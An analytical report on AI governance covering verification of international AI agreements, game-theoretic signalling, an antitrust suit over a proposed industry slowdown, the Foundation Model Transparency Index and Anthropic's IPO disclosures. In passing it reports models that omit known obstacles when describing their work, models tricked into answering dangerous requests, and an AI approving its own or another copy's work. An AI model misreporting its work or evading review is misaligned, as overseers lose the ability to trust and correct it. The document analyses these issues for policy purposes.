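A simpler weakness of hotlines is that they are useful only if both governments want to explain their intentions. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the American defence secretary called his counterparts on an existing hotline, but the Chinese military refused to answer. One researcher suggested that Chinese officers want to avoid being blamed for a mistake or for bringing bad news to their leaders.

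### Daley's case that better monitoring can mean better spying

Many proposals for AI agreements assume that technology will let states verify more while intruding less. Daley agrees that satellites, sensors and automated analysis can do this, but points out that the same tools extract more secrets from whatever a state hands over. A monitor could combine chip records with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and research papers. It could also store the data and analyse them again in five years with a much better AI system, so a cautious state has to consider what its rival might infer then as well as now.

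Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians in the other country then use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled in 1963 partly because the Soviet leader offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

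Daley's main recommendation is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before adopting a system, engineers would test how much information it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its outputs with other data. The INF sensor was a crude filter, since it was used to answer one question about each missile. Modern cryptography might similarly make it possible to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the method.

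Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that filtering could work for large AI data centres against a hostile state. Filters also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. States can avoid the circle, however. In the INF negotiations, American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations and settled for less monitoring than they had first demanded.

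### Keeping sensitive facilities separate

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, is more optimistic. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses look alike and both will spread everywhere. But a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which are easy to distinguish from ordinary ones. If a government ran its military AI on separate computers, inspectors could visit these data centres without learning much about the military systems.

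Excluding military data centres from inspection would help prevent accidental leaks, but it could also create a hiding place. The chips that run a military AI system can often train a new one, so a government that wanted to cheat would train its model there. Inspectors would at least have to know how many chips the excluded site held, and that number is a military secret. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran involved a similar compromise. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this as possibly the most that Iran could safely accept.

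Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification can be sufficient even if it is far from perfect, because a race would be so dangerous that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival is holding back is *q*, a state can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, so even weak evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough to justify it.

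The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a lone racer could expect 15, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and monitoring would help only if it exposed cheating early enough to stop it. Katzke and Futerman justify the low number by arguing that the winner of a race would risk war, loss of control over its own AI, and the end of its democracy. Daley worries about the opposite case, in which the winner gains a lasting monopoly and the leader therefore has no reason to join. Politicians who disagree about verification may therefore be disagreeing about how much winning would be worth.

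### When a statement of intentions reassures a rival

Even in Katzke and Futerman's game, a state that had decided to race would want its rival to hold back, because its payoff would then be 2 instead of 1. It would therefore promise restraint just as a sincere state would, and its rival would learn nothing from the promise. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because making them doesn't lower the speaker's payoff or commit it to anything. A costly signal is an action that an insincere actor would lose too much by copying.

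Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $3 billion to any AI developer. A six-week delay would cost a careful developer $1 billion, because it needed much of that time for safety work anyway. It would cost a reckless developer $5 billion, because that developer would give up a lead it intended to exploit. Only the careful developer gains by delaying, so competitors can take a delay as evidence that a developer is careful. They can't distinguish the two developers by a press release about caution, because it costs almost nothing and both would publish one.

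Anthropic's actual six-week delay is better evidence of its intentions than anything in its framework, but competitors can't be sure how much Anthropic gave up by waiting, since it might have been short of chips or behind schedule anyway. Competitors could judge this better if they knew how many chips stood idle and when Anthropic had planned to start. Hard figures can therefore help a rival decide whether to believe a soft disclosure.

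Giving outsiders access can also help convince rivals that a company follows its own framework, because a company that routinely ignored it would have much more to fear from having METR's staff in its offices. Rivals learn less from OpenAI's narrower terms, since a company with something to hide could more easily accept them.

States usually have too much at stake to rely on each other's word. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a public promise as a fairly weak commitment device. A government that breaks one loses some credibility, but any government would accept that loss if it thought its survival was at risk. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first has this weakness, and a pledge not to build superintelligence would have it too. A conditional promise to hold back if the other side does is more likely to work, but each side then needs a way to see what the other is doing.

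### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

AI companies also need evidence about their rivals. One of Anthropic's two firm promises to delay depends on strong evidence about its competitors' safety. Competitors could provide this evidence by showing each other their safety work, training plans and compute. But companies in a cartel would want much the same information, to check that no member was secretly producing more than agreed.

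On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit relies mainly on events of 12 September. Dario Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that they agreed.

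The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

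American antitrust law also distinguishes joint decisions from separate ones, so the companies' legal position depends largely on whether four public statements amounted to an agreement. The statements contained no shared limit or date that a company could be caught breaking. This vagueness helps the companies in court, but it also means none of them could rely on the others to slow down.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government could mediate talks between laboratories, or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. Whatever its outcome, the suit gives other executives a reason to prefer Amodei's caution. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI has tried to separate itself from the case and invoke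 arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a judge refused to let it separate.

Companies could reduce the legal risk by publishing safety information or by giving confidential plans to an outside body that tells competitors only whether each company has complied. Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar third party for states, but warn that it works only if both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets.

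### Publishing all the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes ending most secrecy in AI research. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree to jointly regulate advanced AI under "total research transparency". Anyone could see nearly everything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would remain secret.

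A METR employee who had just run the organisation's review of risks at four AI companies supported the idea in a July 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. The strongest part of the argument comes from that review. METR had to decide in advance which questions to ask and justify each one, and it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of the employee compared the process to inspecting a building's security by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

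If all research were public, outside scientists could follow up on anything that looked odd. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault, could see whether a developer was breaking the rules. A company would also find it much harder to train hidden loyalties into a model that governments rely on. And companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms that everyone could copy immediately.

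The post acknowledges that the world's most valuable companies would lose most of their intellectual property and that the United States would give up "a huge chunk" of its lead over China. The METR employee therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg think even a modest agreement would be a mistake. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. A slowdown would then give China time to catch up.

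They also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help to design a protein, with no change that an inspector could count. Their historical warning is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Some of the knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They would instead deny China and its allies advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise for as long as possible. (Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains these arguments, with editing by Dodge and Hochberg.)

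Their point about verification is strong against rules on how people use a model, but weaker against rules on large training runs, which need data centres full of chips. Their alternative also depends on tracking those chips. They describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese organisations that rent restricted chips through cloud services, and admit that current enforcement has gaps. If governments can't tell where the chips are, an embargo has much the same problem as a treaty. Their prediction that China would cheat is harder to dismiss, since Oliker and colleagues note that Russia secretly built a missile that the INF Treaty banned.

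### How much disclosure would speed up a rival

Dodge and Hochberg and the METR employee agree that total research transparency would help China catch up, but they disagree about how much that would matter. Under Plan A, both countries would limit their progress and watch each other, so a Chinese company that learned an American method could not freely use it to race ahead. But if China hid a project from inspectors, as Dodge and Hochberg expect, that project would get American research without sharing any in return.

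How much publication would help rivals depends on how much of the American lead comes from secret methods rather than chips. Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China and is a year ahead in algorithms and data. Epoch AI's best guess is that a year of such progress is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The combined lead would then be a factor of 100, and publishing everything would cut it to 10. That would remove half of the lead, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Publication would remove only about a quarter of the lead at the low end of Epoch AI's range, a factor of 2 a year, and more than 60 per cent at the high end, a factor of 50.

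Rivals also learn a good deal without disclosure. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western models, which it could get by using them. If so, secrecy about research protects less of the American lead than it would have to for their argument to hold.

Most proposals for AI transparency involve much less disclosure than Plan A. A training compute total or a framework's rule for halting a release contains no code or training method, so it would help a competitor far less than publishing the research would. The risk of speeding up rivals is therefore a good reason to be careful with capability forecasts and detailed chip data, but not to withhold everything.

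## What developers agree to publish and what they withhold

A developer can favour transparency in general and still object to every particular disclosure, so its conduct is the best evidence of what it will accept. The most detailed record of that conduct is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at several American universities have compiled since 2023. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. No newer edition seems to have appeared, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 scores in October 2026.

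### The 2025 Transparency Index

The Index scores a company and its flagship model on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 are about what went into the model, such as data and compute; 30 are about the model itself, including its risks; and 36 are about how people use it and how the company handles problems. Seven companies prepared their own answers. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public documents by hand and with an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

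A company earns a point for disclosing information, even if the information is unfavorable or unverified. A company that reported very high carbon emissions would earn the same point as one that reported very low emissions.

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which both sell mainly to businesses. The best-known American developers were in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26 and the French company Mistral 18. xAI and the image generator Midjourney shared last place with 14.

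Most of the fall from the 2024 average of 58 reflects changes in the questions and the companies scored. The researchers replaced or rewrote 91 of the 100 questions, often to make them stricter, and added four companies that all scored badly. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about 6 points. That figure combines large gains at IBM and Writer with losses of 37 points at Mistral and 29 at Meta.

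Some companies withdrew information they had previously given. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, which it had reported as 6 × 10^23 FLOP for an earlier model. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), according to which 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. The drop matters because answering the index's questions had led companies to publish new information, on about 17 topics each in 2024.

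### Results for compute, data and risk

On average, companies answered 26 per cent of the nine questions about compute. IBM and Writer answered all nine and were the only companies to give the total compute for their final training run. The other 11 averaged 12 per cent, mostly by naming who supplied their compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney answered none. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute are also the most secretive about it.

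Companies disclosed even less about the properties of their training data, averaging 15 per cent. Eight of the 13 gave no information about its size, languages or subject matter. None reported how much of the data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. That omission also makes soft disclosures harder to interpret, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill.

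The average for risks was 32 per cent, and fewer companies had an answer as the questions became more demanding. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, and seven gave thresholds for when a risk would be too high. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM gave enough detail for someone else to repeat its tests. By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models do well.

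### American and Chinese developers

The Index can be used to test whether American companies prefer soft disclosures while Chinese companies that release their weights prefer hard figures. The table gives the average percentage of questions each group answered.

| Group | Compute | Data properties | Model information | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (American, closed weights) | 7 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 52 |
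| Meta (American, open weights) | 22 | 20 | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek (Chinese, open weights) | 28 | 20 | 75 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistral (French, closed weights) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| IBM and Writer (American, sell to businesses) | 100 | 70 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

A company's decision to release weights probably explains these results better than its nationality does. The five closed American developers differ greatly from the two Chinese ones, as expected, but Meta's results look much more like Alibaba's and DeepSeek's than like Google's. A company gains little by hiding the size and design of a model that anyone can download. Mistral fits this explanation too, because the Index scored it on a model whose weights the company had kept private.

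Chinese companies publish hard figures unevenly. Alibaba answered only one of the nine compute questions. DeepSeek answered four, and its account of its training time and hardware is unusually useful, but the researchers did not credit it with a compute total. Two companies are a very small sample, and the researchers warn that their American perspective and English-language searches may have put Chinese companies at a disadvantage on topics such as government oversight. xAI disclosed almost no information, hard or soft.

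### What the models' documents contain

The next table compares six developers item by item. The rows for Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral describe the models in the 2025 Index, and their later models may differ.

| Developer and model | Training compute | Parameters | Training data | Safety framework | Account of risk | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) | No | No | Not disclosed | Yes | System card and regular risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
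| OpenAI: o3 (2025) for the figures, GPT-6.2 (2026) for the rest | No | No | 1 of 12 questions on how it got the data | Yes | System card with a ruling on each threshold | Leadership, advised by a staff safety group |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 (2025) | No | No | 4 of 12 questions | Yes | Model card, published late | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| DeepSeek: R1 (2025) | No total, but hardware and training time | Yes | Size, and 2 of 12 questions | None in METR's count | No risk tests published at release | No framework that names anyone |
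| Alibaba: Qwen 3 (2025) | No | Yes | Size, and 2 of 12 questions | None in METR's count | No risk tests published at release | No framework that names anyone |
| Mistral: Medium 3 (2025) | No | No | None of 12 questions | None by November 2025 | No risk tests published at release | No framework that names anyone |

Mistral may disclose more in private to the EU's AI Office because it signed the European code of practice. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, describes a wider shift in which recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to private recipients.

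The newest American models continue the pattern. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's models, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, but describes a lengthy system card. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the section on training data and process shares a page with sections on crowd workers and usage policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training, and its assessment of dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

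OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers threat modelling, safeguards and the company's internal use of the models. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Outsiders therefore know which dangers OpenAI thinks the models pose, but not how large the models are.

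OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave both the number of parameters, 175 billion, and the training compute. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. With the same release, it published a system card describing the risks it had found and what it had done about them. OpenAI was therefore already replacing hard disclosure with soft before any company had published a safety framework.

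### Why developers withhold figures

Developers still usually cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the Index's 100 questions with the same sentence, which said that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific, arguing that its FLOP total and parameter count "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if combined with information such as the architecture and a summary of the training data.

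Google is right that publishing a model's training compute and parameter count together reveals more than publishing either alone. Under the usual formula, anyone who knows the training compute and how many parameters the model uses for each token can calculate the number of training tokens. For example, 6 × 10^25 FLOP and 500 billion parameters imply 20 trillion tokens. A competitor that knew only the compute could not tell whether the company had trained a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. Google's argument is therefore reasonable against publishing both figures but weak against publishing compute alone.

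IBM and Writer have disclosed cost figures, but this doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million: $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final pre-training run and post-training. Writer estimated $7 million to $8 million. These are small models, and neither company is trying to build the most capable one in the world. Their customers also want to know what they are buying, because a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks. OpenAI has more secrets that a competitor would want and many more customers who would never read a data summary.

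Companies may also withhold figures to hide their release plans from rivals, but there is little evidence that this is a major reason. Google and Anthropic do not mention it in the explanations that Wan and colleagues quote, and nine of the 13 companies published some kind of roadmap for future models or products. Companies that advertise future products may still want to control the timing, but publishing a compute total after release would not affect that.

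Copyright is a better-supported explanation for secrecy about data, although companies rarely offer it. Publishers and authors have sued several developers for training on their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources would help future plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues identify this litigation as a disincentive to disclosure, and IBM's behaviour supports them by showing that a company confident about its sources can profit from describing them. IBM discloses its licensed sources and advertises this, contrasting its models with others "trained on pirated data".

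Companies that let anyone download their models also withhold information about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Fear of lawsuits probably explains part of this secrecy. Competition could also explain some of it, since the recipe would help a rival build the next model, but these companies have already accepted a good deal of competition by releasing their models.

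The security argument for withholding information is stronger for some items than for others. Google warned that detailed information about training data could help someone "poison" it by planting harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. This is a good reason not to publish a list of websites, but knowing that a model learned from 15 trillion tokens would not help an attacker. Google also warned that its numbers could help people reverse-engineer its models, which is plausible for architecture and much less so for a FLOP total.

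AI developers can publish the general outline of their defences, as security companies often do. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described their precautions, some because the researchers had asked. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security when declining to answer other questions.

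Copying is a real threat, but competitors can copy a model without knowing its unpublished technical figures. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, and withholding Claude's parameter count would not stop them.

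### The Seoul exception

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to be open with the public about how they manage severe risks, unless doing so would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to ...".

This test is fairly demanding on paper, because commercial sensitivity alone is not enough. The harm to the company must be out of proportion to the benefit to society. But each company applies the test to itself, and the commitments do not require it to disclose or explain its use of the exception. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires companies to describe and justify their redactions.

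The Seoul promise also covers only risk management. The companies never agreed to publish compute totals or parameter counts, so they do not need the exception to withhold them. Google nevertheless used the same kind of reasoning as the exception when it explained its refusal to disclose FLOP, concluding that the risk to its trade secrets outweighed the benefit of publication. Its argument would be more persuasive if someone other than Google had weighed the two.

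### Why developers say little about decisions

Accounts of decisions contain few trade secrets, so companies need other reasons to withhold them, and the clearest is legal liability. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because test scores attract customers, while a description of risks could help customers who later sue. This explanation became stronger when California used OpenAI's own publications against the company in the Hugging Face case.

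It is harder to show that developers withhold information to avoid embarrassment, because American developers do publish embarrassing test results. OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that they were easier to trick into answering dangerous requests before it adjusted them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a higher estimate of catastrophic risk and attributed the rise to greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

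These admissions are all about models, and companies publish much less about what their executives and staff did. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer gave the Index an organisational chart for the teams behind their flagship models. The public learned from a committee member's testimony in a lawsuit that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for delays. A company might keep quiet about such disputes to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, or to let colleagues disagree freely. The available evidence doesn't show which of these reasons apply.

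Embarrassment can also push companies to disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Wan and colleagues explain the middling scores of the five large American developers in a similar way. These companies seem to want to avoid a very low score but have no strong reason to earn a high one.

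The desire for flexibility is the best-supported explanation, because companies have publicly acted on it. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. It gave no company a grade above C+. A developer that expects to change its mind has good reason to avoid precise promises, which would explain why companies that publish long lists of threats are vague about when they would stop.

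There is a reasonable case for letting companies revise their rules, since a rule based on this year's tests may be useless next year, and a company that had to keep it would waste effort on the wrong danger. But that doesn't justify keeping the reasons private. A developer could change its policy as often as it liked and still publish who made each change and why.

### Anthropic's 2025 proposal

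In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that it would accept. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) would have applied only to the largest developers, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. Each developer would have to:

- write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and harm from misaligned models
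- certify that it was complying with the framework
- publish a system card when it released a model, with a summary of its tests, results and safeguards
- tell the truth about its compliance, so that a false statement would break the law and existing protections for whistleblowers would apply

Companies could redact sensitive information. Anthropic wanted the rules to stay "lightweight and flexible", because testing methods can go out of date within months. It also hoped the disclosures would help policymakers decide whether they needed stronger rules.

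Almost everything on the list is soft. Computing power appears only as one way to decide which companies the law covers, and Anthropic did not propose that anyone publish a compute total, a parameter count or a description of training data. It also left out several soft disclosures, so a company would not have to name the person who decides on a release, report incidents or let an outsider check its certificate of compliance.

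The proposal would have required very little new work from Anthropic, which pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had frameworks like the one proposed. Most of the burden would have fallen on large developers that published less. The proposal may still have been worthwhile, and Anthropic argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. But it would not have stopped them from weakening the promises they disclosed. Seven months later, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause and published the new policy and its reasons, which the proposal would have allowed.

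Anthropic has since changed its position. Its chief executive's November 2026 plan includes outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, which the 2025 proposal did not. California's SB 53, which the governor signed two months after the 2025 proposal, has similar core requirements but adds incident reports.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic answered none of the Index's nine questions about compute in 2025. On 26 October 2026 it disclosed a good deal about its computing in a public prospectus of nearly 440 pages, filed for its share offering. Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose the facts that matter to investors, who can sue if a prospectus is misleading. Most readers of a safety framework have no such recourse and can only complain.

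Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 per cent went on serving customers, and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. The filing also listed Anthropic's large contracts by supplier. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), an amended version on 2 November put Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. The company also disclosed that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September.

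These disclosures weaken the argument that a developer's cost structure has to stay secret. Anthropic had called such information proprietary, but when it wanted to raise money from the public, it published a large part of it in a prospectus that competitors could also read. The company evidently judged that the share offering was worth the loss of secrecy, and it had never had a comparable safety reason to disclose the same facts.

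A spending figure gives a very rough limit on training compute. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, $5.93 billion would buy about 3 billion GPU-hours. At the speed DeepSeek's staff measured, that would produce about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, some 40 times California's threshold. Anthropic uses different chips at different prices, so the true total could be several times higher or lower. More importantly, the total does not show how much compute went into any one model. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource, and the prospectus does not explain how it is divided between training, research and customers. The prospectus also omits the share of each type of chip and the total power capacity.

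| Figure in Anthropic's filings | Investor's question | Safety regulator's remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| About $895.4 billion in future commitments | Can the company pay its bills if growth slows? | How large will its next training run be, and when will it start? |
| At least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in six months | How much does it cost to stay competitive? | How much compute went into each model? |
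| More than 90% of code contributions written by Claude | How much can a staff of about 5,300 produce? | Who reviews the code, and does Claude write the software that monitors Claude? |
| 5 to 7% of revenue from customers who broke the terms of service | How much income might disappear? | What did those customers do with the model? |

An investor can compare Anthropic's $895.4 billion contract total with the roughly $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments and the $70 billion that falls due within 12 months, both reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The total is much less useful to an official who wants to know what Anthropic will build, because some of the contracts run until 2036 and they cover customers' use as well as training. It also excludes deals without a fixed price, including $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips.

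The share of code that Claude writes is closer to a measure of safety, since Anthropic's framework treats the automation of research as a danger, but it measures output. Suppose Claude writes 90 per cent of the code at two companies. At one, engineers choose every task and read every change, while at the other, Claude chooses the tasks and another copy of Claude approves the results. Investors might value the companies equally, but a regulator should be far more worried about the second. To tell them apart, the regulator would need an account of how people at each company make decisions.

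Securities law does not reliably make companies publish technical figures either. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years. Apart from naming their compute provider, the only compute question in the Index that any of them answered was on carbon emissions, which Meta disclosed. Training one model probably costs too little, relative to the size of these businesses, for investors to demand the figure. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has filed for an offering confidentially, so the public cannot yet make the same comparison for it.

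Anthropic's prospectus also contained soft disclosures. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the prospectus disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns. In the first of 88 risk factors, the company warns that its models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways and may do so again. Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from describing risks to the public, but it encourages them to describe risks to investors, because omitting a risk from a prospectus is more legally dangerous than disclosing it.

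The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 are thorough but not very informative about severe dangers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The risk factors take up 93 pages, which helps protect Anthropic from claims that it failed to warn shareholders. A safety official would still have to ask how likely Anthropic thinks each danger is and what would make it stop.
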